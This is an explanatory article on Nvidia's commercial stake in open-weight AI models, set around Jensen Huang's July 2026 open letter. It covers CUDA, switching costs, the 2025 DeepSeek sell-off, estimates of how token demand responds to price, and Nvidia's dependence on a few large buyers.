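# Nvidia's commercial interest in open-weight AI models and Jensen Huang's July 2026 open letter

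## Up to 2024: how Nvidia earns its money and why developers matter to it

On July 24, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, used his first post on the social network X to share an open letter about artificial intelligence. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies behind the letter, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, and described it as a warning to Washington not to over-restrict AI models that anyone can download. Nvidia sells the chips on which such models run. How far this business explains Huang's position depends on what Nvidia sells, who buys it, and why buyers find it hard to switch to another supplier.

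### Who buys chips, and for what

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that a computer has tuned on large amounts of text. The maker of an open-weight model publishes that list. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that Huang shared, describes models that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". That description doesn't require the maker to publish the training data or training code, which is why people in the field often say "open-weight" rather than "open-source". The maker of a closed model keeps the weights and offers the model as a paid or free service. Closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly this way.

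AI models need chips for training, which produces the model's weights, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users, one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster of chips for weeks or months, which few organizations can afford. Inference continues for as long as people use the model. In his May 2026 letter to shareholders, part of Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026), Huang wrote that inference had overtaken training as the dominant workload.

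The same Nvidia hardware can train AI models and run them for users, which is called inference. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), the company named OpenAI, Meta and the French lab Mistral as users of one of its rack-sized systems for both. Open and closed models differ in who chooses the hardware for inference. A closed lab chooses for all its users, usually together with the cloud company that houses its servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has to find chips for it, by buying a server, renting one, or paying a hosting firm that already has one. A model with ten thousand corporate users could in principle lead to ten thousand separate hardware decisions, though the real number is smaller because many users go to the same few hosts.

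Nvidia sells hardware for both closed and open AI models. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held a month after the letter, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic run on Nvidia hardware, as do open ones such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) said that sellers of AI hardware in general benefit when there are more models.

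### The quarter in which the letter appeared

Nvidia's fiscal year runs to the end of January, and the second quarter of its fiscal 2027 closed on July 26, 2026, two days after the letter. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter, 106 percent more than a year earlier. Data centers brought in $89.0 billion, and the other $7.2 billion came from what the company calls edge computing, which includes PCs, cars and robots. Data center revenue had nearly quadrupled in a little over two years, from $22.6 billion in the quarter to April 2024, according to Nvidia's table of past quarters.

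In the quarter when Huang published his letter, the products and services Nvidia sold cost it $24.1 billion to provide. That left a gross profit of $72.1 billion, or 75.0 percent of revenue (the gross margin). Research, salaries and taxes come out of this gross profit, and the remainder is net profit.

An average of this sort need not hold for the next dollar of sales. The change from the previous quarter gives a rough idea of what an added dollar brings:

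| $ billion | Quarter to April 2026 | Quarter to July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.6 | 96.2 | +14.6 |
| Gross profit | 61.2 | 72.1 | +11.0 |
| Operating expenses | 7.6 | 8.4 | +0.8 |
| Operating income | 53.5 | 63.7 | +10.2 |

About 75 cents of each added dollar of revenue became gross profit, and about 70 cents became operating income, because spending on research and administration grew by less than $1 billion. At that rate, another $1 billion in sales would earn Nvidia roughly $700 million before tax. Nvidia therefore has reason to care about even fairly small shifts in demand for computing, including any that a law might cause.

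Higher memory costs and a supply shortage complicate this calculation. As memory costs rose, Kress told investors in August to expect a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent by the end of the fiscal year. The margin was still 74.8 percent in the quarter to October, when Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. The shortage matters more for the letter. Kress said customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the following year, but the company could obtain supplies for growth of only about 70 percent. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028. During a shortage, extra demand lengthens the queue and supports prices before it increases chip sales. So if open models were good for Nvidia's sales in mid-2026, most of the benefit was probably still some years away.

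### What CUDA is

Other companies also make fast AI chips. When Huang explains why customers stay with Nvidia, he usually cites CUDA, the proprietary platform the company introduced in 2006 for programming its graphics processing units (GPUs). In the May 2026 shareholder letter, he called the confidence that CUDA gives customers "one of the deepest moats we have created".

A GPU contains thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. Suppose a programmer wants to add two lists of a million numbers each. On an ordinary processor, she writes a loop that goes through the lists position by position. In CUDA, she writes a short function, called a kernel, that adds the two numbers at one position, and the GPU runs a million copies of it, each with its own position number. The GPU spreads these copies, called threads, over its units. She also has to move the lists into the GPU's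 memory beforehand and fetch the result afterwards. Nvidia's compiler translates the kernel into instructions for Nvidia's chips. In his keynote at the company's GTC conference in March 2026 (transcribed in Nvidia, 2026), Huang said that the programmer writes code as if for single values, that the code fans out into many threads, and that this was much easier than the older way of programming parallel processors.

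Writing a kernel that works is easy in this example. Writing a fast one for the operations in an AI model, chiefly the multiplication of huge tables of numbers, is a specialist's job, because the arithmetic units sit idle unless the programmer plans how data moves between slow and fast memory. Most people who build things with AI never attempt it. They rely on layers that others have written:

- Nvidia's own libraries sit closest to the chip. cuBLAS multiplies matrices, cuDNN performs common neural-network operations, and NCCL passes data between GPUs.
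- PyTorch, an open-source framework, sits on top of them. A researcher writes one line of Python to multiply two matrices, and PyTorch finds out which chip is present and calls the matching library.
- Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang, also open source, load the finished weights, bundle the requests of many users so that the chip stays busy, and manage the memory that each conversation takes up.

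A student who downloads an open model and starts vLLM on a rented GPU depends on all of these layers without writing any CUDA. The upper layers also work on other makers' chips if someone has built and tuned the software underneath. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, has its own counterpart to CUDA, called ROCm. The TPU, a chip Google designed for its own AI work, relies on a compiler called XLA.

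Huang describes CUDA's path to becoming an advantage as a loop in which a large installed base of chips attracts developers, some of them find new algorithms, the algorithms open new markets, and customers in those markets buy more chips. In the keynote he said that the installed base was the hardest part, and that CUDA consumed most of the company's profits in the early years because Nvidia put it on every GeForce gaming card long before it had much use there. The investment paid off when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on Nvidia GPUs and won an image-recognition contest with it in 2012. They were university researchers using hardware made for gamers, and Nvidia could not have identified them as customers in advance. The episode probably explains better than any revenue figure why Nvidia courts people who buy little.

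### Why new open models tend to favor Nvidia's chips

A new model often has a feature that existing software can't handle efficiently, so somebody has to write kernels for it. Since most of the likely users have Nvidia chips, the Nvidia version tends to get the most attention. A model released three days after Huang's post shows how this works now and how much the gap between Nvidia and other chips has narrowed.

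Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and an unusual internal design. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) reported that engineers from Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD were working with the vLLM project to get it running. On release day, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave one command for starting the model and two equally easy options for hardware, a machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips or one with eight AMD MI355X chips. SGLang also supported the model that day, and LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) credited a collaboration with the Moonshot and Nvidia teams.

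So AMD owners did not have to wait, though the details still favored Nvidia. In vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the project's settings file for the model, the default chip is Nvidia's B300, and the tested hardware includes three Nvidia systems and one from AMD. The setup guide, vLLM's *Kimi K3*, directs AMD users to a newer test build because the launch-day version for AMD lacks fixes that one of the faster configurations needs. Nvidia users needed a recent driver to run the standard package.

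The difference is clearer on older chips. Kimi K3 stores most of its weights in a compact four-bit number format. Shakudo, a software vendor, tried to run the model on AMD's MI325X, which it described as the AMD chip that customers could rent at the time. It got an error because the chip has no instructions for that format. Nvidia's H200, from the generation before its current one, also lacks native four-bit arithmetic, yet it is on vLLM's list of tested hardware. Someone had evidently written a workaround for the H200. Much of what people call Nvidia's software advantage is work of this kind, done before customers need it.

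The pattern was similar a year earlier, when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. vLLM (2025) thanked an Nvidia team for tuning and checking the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and an AMD team for making it work on AMD's. Chipmakers now do much of this porting themselves, and Nvidia and AMD both contribute when a model attracts enough attention.

### What it costs to move

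How much work it takes a customer to leave Nvidia depends mostly on how low-level the customer's own code is. Somebody who runs a popular open model, unmodified, on vLLM may need little more than a different installation package and some days of testing. A company that has written its own CUDA kernels must convert them for AMD's ROCm and tune them again, because the best arrangement of memory and threads differs from chip to chip. Moving to Google's TPU is a bigger step because the TPU is not a GPU and CUDA kernels have no direct equivalent on it. Its compiler, XLA, also works best when the sizes of all arrays are fixed in advance, which may require changes to the higher-level code. In each case the customer has to check that the model still gives the same answers at the same speed, and engineers who know the new platform are harder to find.

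A model's design can also make it harder to move away from Nvidia's chips. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, the founder of the chip-research firm argued that TPUs struggle to run the Chinese lab DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had shaped it to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. He said the gains come from designing model, kernels and chip together, and that the "CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA. If he is right, rewriting the software layer would remove only part of the difficulty of leaving Nvidia, and an open model designed on Nvidia hardware would still give Nvidia's chips some advantage in running it.

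The more a customer spends on chips, the more it can save by moving to another platform. Let *F* be the one-time cost of moving, *B* the customer's annual chip spending, and *s* the fraction it would save on the other platform. The customer recovers the cost within a year if *sB* > *F*. In an invented but plausible example, moving takes forty engineers a year at $500,000 each, so *F* is $20 million. If the other platform saves 20 percent, the customer breaks even at a chip budget of $100 million. A lab that spends $10 billion would save $2 billion, a hundred times the cost of moving. A startup that spends $2 million would save $400,000, which is less than the cost of one engineer.

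### Many small developers and a few large labs

Both kinds of customer came up in Huang's April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who asked whether Nvidia's advantage would last. Video Highlight's *Jensen Huang*, a summary of the interview, contrasts professors, who need CUDA underneath a framework like PyTorch, with hyperscalers, which can write kernels for whatever chip they like. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, that run very large cloud data centers. The summary also describes OpenAI as using Triton, its own open-source language for writing kernels, which can target AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

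A Computer Weekly article on CUDA's twentieth anniversary quoted the argument that Nvidia's software engineers keep improving kernels with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft after a sale. But customers that large can bargain and credibly threaten to leave, and the largest have begun to design their own chips. Thousands of small customers lack that leverage. They use what works out of the box, and the tutorials, bug reports and extensions they write make Nvidia's platform work better for the next customer. A large lab's private kernels don't improve the platform for others. This is the main reason to think that a million independent developers protect Nvidia's margin better than a single lab that buys as many chips as all of them combined.

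Open weights also affect who chooses the chips. If AI reaches the public mainly through a few closed models, then a few companies with excellent kernel engineers choose most of the world's inference chips. If a large share runs on open models, many more people choose, and most of them have no kernel engineers. On the August 2026 earnings call, Huang said that "nearly all open models run on NVIDIA" and attributed this to the reach of CUDA. He cited no data, and he had reason to put it strongly, because an analyst had just asked whether the rise of open models might hurt the company. The launch of Kimi K3 fits with what he said about defaults, though.

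In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia said that over 7.5 million developers were "using CUDA and our other software tools". At a conference in March, the company honored 6 million developers in *20 Years of CUDA*, apparently a narrower count of CUDA users alone. A brochure from the same conference, Nvidia's *2026 Highlights* (2026), quotes Forbes as saying there were over 4 million. Nvidia doesn't explain in any of these documents who qualifies, whether somebody who once downloaded a toolkit still counts, or how many have ever written a kernel. The figures support the claim that the group is large, but they can't be used to estimate how dependent its members are on Nvidia. The company's staffing may be better evidence of what it values. According to the same annual report, more than half of its engineers work on software.

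Revenue is another rough measure, but it is easy to misread. In its filing for the quarter of the letter, Nvidia splits data center sales into $48.7 billion from hyperscalers and $40.3 billion from "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". Sales to the second group grew by 138 percent in a year, and sales to hyperscalers by 102 percent. On the August call, Huang described the buyers in the second group as customers who don't buy custom chips and need a whole system built for them. The group includes cloud companies that specialize in renting out Nvidia hardware, so the $40.3 billion doesn't measure the independent developers' share. Kress said on the same call that hyperscalers were among these cloud companies' tenants, which means some of the second group's money comes indirectly from the first.

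### Open models before 2025

Nvidia had been making money from other companies' open models for some time before Huang signed his open letter in July 2026. The most important example is Llama, the family of models that Meta began to release in 2023. In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The vLLM project announced support for Llama 3.1 on July 23, the day of the release, and published a guide to serving models on AMD's MI300X three months later. Nvidia also launched a service that July for companies that wanted to adapt Llama 3.1 to their own data. It earned money both from Meta, which bought chips to train the model, and from businesses that had paid Meta nothing for the model but needed chips to run it.

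### The objection that CUDA is closed

Critics of the July 2026 letter have pointed out that Nvidia wants models to be free to copy and modify while it keeps CUDA, the software layer between those models and its chips, proprietary. The letter's signatories praise open weights because organizations want to know "that they will not become locked into a single provider", but a company with years of CUDA kernels in its codebase could want the same assurance about its chip supplier. Nvidia has also protected CUDA through its license terms. Terms that drew attention in early 2024 forbade users to decompile the platform's output in order to translate it for other makers' hardware.

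Nvidia's standard answer is Huang's phrase that the company is "vertically integrated but horizontally open". He means that it designs chips, systems and libraries together, then lets anyone build on them. The claim of openness is partly true. Nvidia has published the source code of much of its software, including TensorRT-LLM (an inference engine), NCCL, CUTLASS (building blocks for fast matrix kernels) and the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel. It gave the KAI Scheduler, which shares out GPUs among jobs, to an independent foundation. Its engineers also contribute to vLLM and SGLang, which rivals use as well. But Nvidia keeps the source code of the compiler and of central libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN to itself. Red Hat (2025), which sells support for vLLM and so has an interest in the comparison, noted that TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia's chips, even though its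 code is public. The couple of hundred thousand public projects around CUDA that Huang cites are mostly open software that other people have built on a closed base.

A better reply is that a model's weights are numbers, and Nvidia's licenses don't cover them when another lab publishes them. Red Hat lists Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and Google's TPU among the hardware that vLLM supports. In the 2026 presentation *Project Update*, Smith, one of vLLM's core maintainers, adds Amazon's and Huawei's AI chips and counts more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 large companies. AMD has also worked on vLLM, and its *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* reports that an offshoot of vLLM for images, sound and video ran on AMD chips from the first day, in November 2025. So a rule that protected open weights would protect AMD's customers as much as Nvidia's.

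This answers the charge that open models are a device for tying people to Nvidia. It also slightly weakens Nvidia's commercial case for them. Once AMD's engineers have made a popular model run well in vLLM, the cost *F* of moving falls for every small customer, including startups that could never have paid for that work themselves. Nvidia's advantage among small developers is then safest where the shared software hasn't caught up, as with new designs, modified models and older chips. The reply doesn't address the complaint about CUDA itself. A firm that follows the letter's advice to avoid dependence on one model provider can swap Kimi for Llama in an afternoon, but it must still rewrite its own CUDA kernels if it wants to change chips.

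## 2025: DeepSeek and the question whether cheaper models sell more chips

In January 2025, a Chinese open-weight model gave investors a reason to doubt that better AI would always need more of Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, had released the weights of V3, a general-purpose model, in late December 2024. On January 20 it released R1, which builds on V3 and writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) puts the prices of V3 and R1 at about a tenth of what rivals charged.

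### What the training cost left out

The cost of training V3 alarmed investors. In its technical report, DeepSeek said training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips to comply with American export rules. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run took just under two months. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training run.

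The comparison was too favorable to DeepSeek. According to the technical report, the $5.6 million figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and trial runs with other designs and data. It also left out salaries, the purchase price of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. So $5.6 million was roughly the cost of renting the chips for one training run once the design and data were settled, though many people took it for the cost of building a rival to OpenAI.

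On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history.

### Why investors sold, and what Huang replied

Investors had valued Nvidia's shares on the expectation that each generation of models would need a larger cluster than the last. DeepSeek had apparently come close to matching the best models with a small cluster of second-rate chips, and it had published its methods. If American labs copied those methods, they might cancel some of their chip orders. Investors also worried about who would pay for the data centers that cloud companies were already building. Those companies had assumed that the best models would command high prices, which would be harder to charge when a model of similar quality was free.

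This reasoning works if the amount of AI that people want is more or less fixed. Fewer chips per answer then means fewer chips.

Nvidia replied on the day of the fall with a statement that praised R1 and pointed out that inference needs large numbers of its GPUs. In a recorded conversation for the data-storage company DDN in February, Huang said investors had wrongly pictured AI as one big training run followed by answers that needed little computing. He said a growing part of the computing went into later training and into reasoning. On Nvidia's earnings call of February 26, he said that reasoning models could use a hundred times as much computing as models that answer straight away.

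That argument was about how much computing an answer takes. R1's price per token was low, but it generated many more tokens per question than V3 did. By July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 revived the old fear, Huang was relying more on an argument about price. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, he said that the market had "misunderstood the impact of DeepSeek the first time" and that free AI should be great for chips. Unlike the earlier argument, this one depends on how much more people use AI when its price falls.

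### When a price cut raises spending

Spending on computation is the price per unit times the number of units bought. When the price falls, people buy more, so spending can rise or fall. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity *ε* is the same at every price *p*, the quantity *Q* is proportional to *p*^(−*ε*), and spending *pQ* is proportional to *p*^(1−*ε*). A price cut therefore raises spending only if *ε* is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if *ε* is exactly 1. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a paper on cryptocurrency mining, derives the same condition for spending on AI inference without assuming a constant elasticity.

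Suppose the price of a token falls to one fifth of what it was:

| Elasticity | Use, as a multiple of the old level | Spending, as a multiple of the old level | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5^1.2 ≈ 6.9 | 6.9 ÷ 5 ≈ 1.38 | +38% |
| 0.8 | 5^0.8 ≈ 3.6 | 3.6 ÷ 5 ≈ 0.72 | −28% |

Token use grows several times over in both cases, but the chip industry gains more than a third in one and loses more than a quarter in the other. So reports of soaring AI use, which Nvidia's supporters often cite, don't settle whether cheaper models sell more chips.

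The case with an elasticity above 1 is called the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal use, because they made steam power cheaper and factories and railways then used much more of it. If an engine needs half as much coal per unit of work, coal use rises only when the amount of work more than doubles. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the paradox on X as the DeepSeek panic spread.

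The effect Jevons described does not always follow when a technology becomes more efficient, and researchers who model AI's electricity use disagree about whether it applies to AI. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) assumes that a tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold, which implies an elasticity above 1, and uses DeepSeek as its example. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that computing makes up only a small part of an AI service's value.

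Nvidia has reason to believe that demand for computation is elastic, because its own chips keep making computation cheaper. Nvidia (2025) said in its results for the quarter to October 2025 that its Blackwell chips processed ten times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. If customers had wanted only a fixed amount of computation, such gains would have shrunk the company's market long ago.

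### Why the price fell also matters

The table above applies if tokens became cheaper because each one needed fewer chips. The price can also fall because the seller takes a smaller markup, in which case the condition for Nvidia is much easier to meet.

In a hypothetical case, a closed lab sells a million tokens for $10, of which $4 pays for computing. Then a similar open model appears, and competition among hosting firms cuts the price to $5, while computing still costs $4. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.8, use rises by 74 percent. Customers spend 13 percent less on tokens, but spending on computing for inference rises by 74 percent because each token takes as much chip time as before. Spending on computing would rise at any elasticity above zero.

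Actual price cuts combine both causes. DeepSeek's models were cheap partly because they activate only a small part of the network for each token, which saves chip time, and partly because the company charged little. Closed labs also spend a good deal of their markup on chips to train the next model, so Nvidia could lose some training sales if those labs have to lower their prices. Still, Huang's claim about chips could hold even if the elasticity for tokens is below 1.

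### Estimates of demand for tokens

The elasticity is hard to measure because better models cost more and also attract more users, so a high price can go with high use in raw data. Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes their prices and token counts.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful early attempt to measure how use of AI models responds to price. It was written by economists at MIT, Boston University and Microsoft, one of whom also works for Amazon. Many firms host the same open model at different prices, and because the weights are the same everywhere, differences in use between hosts can't come from the quality of the model. The economists related each host's daily tokens to its price, adjusting for speed, delay and the length of text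 it accepts. A simple regression gave an elasticity of 0.55. The estimate rose to 1.08 when they compared only hosts of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between hosts and for each model's daily ups and downs.

Demirer and colleagues concluded that a short-run Jevons effect was unlikely, although an elasticity of 1.11 appears to support Huang. A customer who switches to a cheaper host raises the measured elasticity even if total use hasn't changed, so the elasticity for the whole market must be smaller. They added that OpenRouter's software often picks the host, partly by price, which may exaggerate the response further.

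Even the 1.11 estimate may not hold. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, repeated the analysis with data licensed from OpenRouter that run to April 2026. They got similar results with the looser controls (0.45 and 1.17), but with the strictest controls the estimate had the wrong sign (more use at higher prices) and was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

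Comparisons between different models give lower estimates. Zhang and colleagues compared the market shares of competing models on OpenRouter from February 2024 to May 2026, adjusting for capability, speed and developer, and found an elasticity of about 0.7. They warned that expensive models may have advantages that benchmarks miss, which would make the estimate too low. They had hoped to use DeepSeek's arrival as a natural experiment, but this failed because rivals barely changed their list prices, even though DeepSeek took customers from older models.

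*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, plotted each model's use against its average cost. A 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. The study did not adjust for model quality, so this result is weak evidence of how a price cut would affect use.

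Rented cloud computing is closer to what Nvidia's customers sell. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects three estimates for it, of which only the oldest is above 1.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Hosts of the same open model, 2025 | 1.11 |
| Borri and colleagues | The same, with licensed data to April 2026 | No clear effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competing models, adjusted for capability | About 0.7 |
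| Aubakirova and colleagues | All models, unadjusted | 0.05–0.07 |
| *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* | Rented cloud computing, three studies | 1.2 (2013 data), 0.63–0.94, about 0.5 |

On this evidence, demand for tokens is probably inelastic over days and weeks, but nobody has a good estimate for the years over which Nvidia plans. A company that learns today that the price of tokens has halved won't double its use this week. Next year, though, it may build a product that would have been too expensive before, and none of these methods would detect that. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the huge growth in token use is consistent with a long-run effect.

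OpenRouter's volume rose from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71 percent a year, according to Zhang and colleagues. Dividing the logarithmic change in volume by that in price would give an elasticity of almost 3. But this attributes all the growth to price, when the platform itself was also growing and models became able to do far more. Borri and colleagues found that requests in which a model calls an outside tool, a sign that it is working as an agent, went from almost nothing in 2024 to about half of all tokens by April 2026. This growth supports Huang's February 2025 argument that new ways of using AI take more computing at least as well as it supports the argument about price.

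Token counts also overstate the growth in chip demand, because a large and rising share of tokens is text that the host has already processed and cached. Reusing that text takes much less computing than processing it again.

### How much cheaper open models are, and how much people use them

By the end of 2025, open models cost 87 to 90 percent less than closed ones that scored equally well on benchmarks. Demirer and colleagues estimated this by relating the list prices of 152 models to an index of test scores and to whether the weights were open. Benchmarks may miss some of what customers pay for, such as reliability or support, so part of the price gap may reflect differences in quality.

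Estimates of open models' share of use vary with the date and the measure. Demirer and colleagues found that it rose from about 25 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025. Borri and colleagues found that in mid-April 2026 open models had 48.4 percent of tokens but only 15.3 percent of spending. On average, customers therefore paid about one fifth as much per open token as per closed token, the same ratio as in the worked example above.

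Neither share measures how much of Nvidia's hardware runs open models. The token share probably overstates it, because many open models are small and need little computing per token. The dollar share probably understates it, because markup makes up more of the price of a closed token. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens. Its customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and its data excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT directly. Open models' share of all AI use is therefore likely to be well below 48 percent.

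### What Nvidia's revenue can and can't show

The investors who sold in January 2025 expected Nvidia's sales to suffer, and so far they have been wrong. Nvidia's revenue was $35.1 billion in the quarter to October 2024, the last it had reported before R1 appeared. Quarterly revenue rose to $57.0 billion a year later, then by another 103 percent to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Data center revenue grew slightly faster in that second year, from $51.2 billion to $107.6 billion. Meanwhile, the price of a given level of AI capability kept falling and open models improved. Nvidia's gross margin also rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent between October 2025 and October 2026, so it didn't have to cut its margins to sell more.

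Huang's view predicts this growth, which counts heavily against the simplest bearish case, that efficient models quickly make large chip orders unnecessary. It doesn't show that cheaper models caused the growth, because closed labs and cloud companies were expanding at the same time for their own reasons. Nvidia's release reporting the $57.0 billion also listed a plan with OpenAI to install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, a first commitment from Anthropic for 1 gigawatt, and projects with Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI involving hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Zhang and colleagues cite capital spending plans of about $325 billion for 2025 at the four largest American cloud companies, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. Companies were betting much of this money on future demand and stronger models, and might have spent it even if tokens had stayed expensive.

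The chip shortage makes the revenue figures even harder to interpret, because somewhat lower demand for tokens in 2026 might have shortened the wait for chips without reducing Nvidia's sales. A better test would compare sales to customers who mostly run open models with sales to customers who mostly run closed ones, but Nvidia doesn't publish that breakdown.

### Cheap models and open models

Huang's case for open weights needs more than the claim that cheaper AI sells more chips, because closed models can be cheap too. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive closed model, in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues saw total use on OpenRouter grow with it and rival models lose little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released later that month, mostly drew users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The only launch they studied that visibly lifted total use above its trend was xAI's Grok Code Fast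 1, another inexpensive closed model, which also helped push down the share of open models in late 2025. If price is what matters, Nvidia could also do well with cheap closed models.

Open weights add competition between hosts. A closed lab decides who may sell its model and usually keeps the price fixed, but anyone with enough GPUs can download an open model and charge less than other hosts. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosting firms on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, with most of the newcomers serving open models. At least ten firms offered each of the 14 most widely hosted open models. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5 percent of weeks for open models and 0.9 percent for closed ones. This competition tends to push prices toward the cost of computing, which lowers the markup without changing the chip time needed per token. An analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's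 *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* said that customers who get their models free have more money for hardware.

The case that open weights sell more chips is weakest when users simply switch from closed models. If a company moves a task from Claude to Kimi and changes nothing else, the task needs about as many chips as before, or fewer if the open model is smaller. Extra demand comes from tasks that nobody would have run at closed-model prices. There is some sign of such tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play and storytelling made up more than half of open-model use, and hobbyists might well not have paid ten times the price for it. But nobody has measured how much open-model use is new and how much would otherwise have gone to closed models. When users only switch, Nvidia gains mainly if the closed model was running on another company's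 chips.

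## 2025 to mid-2026: Nvidia's largest customers design their own chips

Some closed models already run on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. Google trains and runs its Gemini models mainly on its own TPUs, Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips from Google and Amazon, and OpenAI has designed a chip with Broadcom. All three also use Nvidia hardware, in quantities few other customers can match. If they move more of their work to other chips, Nvidia will need other buyers, and companies that run open-weight models are obvious candidates.

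### How much Nvidia depends on a few buyers

American accounting rules require a company to disclose every customer that brings in at least 10 percent of its revenue, but it needn't name them. Nvidia published these customers' annual shares of its revenue in *Segment Information*, a note in its fiscal 2026 report, and the later shares in its filing for the quarter to July 2026.

| Period | Customers with at least 10% of revenue | Combined share |
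|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 13% | 13% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 12%, 11%, 11% | 34% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 23%, 16% | 39% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 22%, 14% | 36% |
| Half-year to July 2026 | 16%, 15%, 13% | 44% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 16% | 16% |

Fortune (2025) drew attention to the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from its top two customers, which was 39 percent in the quarter to July 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Sales still appeared concentrated a year later. Three customers accounted for 44 percent of Nvidia's sales between late January and late July 2026, although only one exceeded 10 percent in the second three months. Given Nvidia's revenue in each quarter, at least one of the three must have fallen from about a fifth of sales to less than a tenth. Large orders arrive unevenly, so the half-year figures are the safer guide.

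### Server makers and the companies that use the chips

The percentages above refer to direct customers, the companies that pay Nvidia. If Microsoft orders racks of GPUs from Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, Foxconn buys the chips and builds the servers. Nvidia then records Foxconn as the direct customer and Microsoft as an indirect one. Cloud companies and AI labs can also buy directly from Nvidia, so the same company may be both a direct and an indirect customer.

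Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion, or 28 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76 percent of its data center revenue from Taiwanese customers. The customer with 16 percent could therefore be a cloud company or a manufacturer that builds servers for several cloud companies.

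Nvidia has to estimate its indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. It disclosed that some indirect customers each account for 10 percent or more of revenue, but it doesn't publish the percentages. It also said that one "AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. A lab can therefore be one of the largest sources of demand for Nvidia's chips without appearing in the table.

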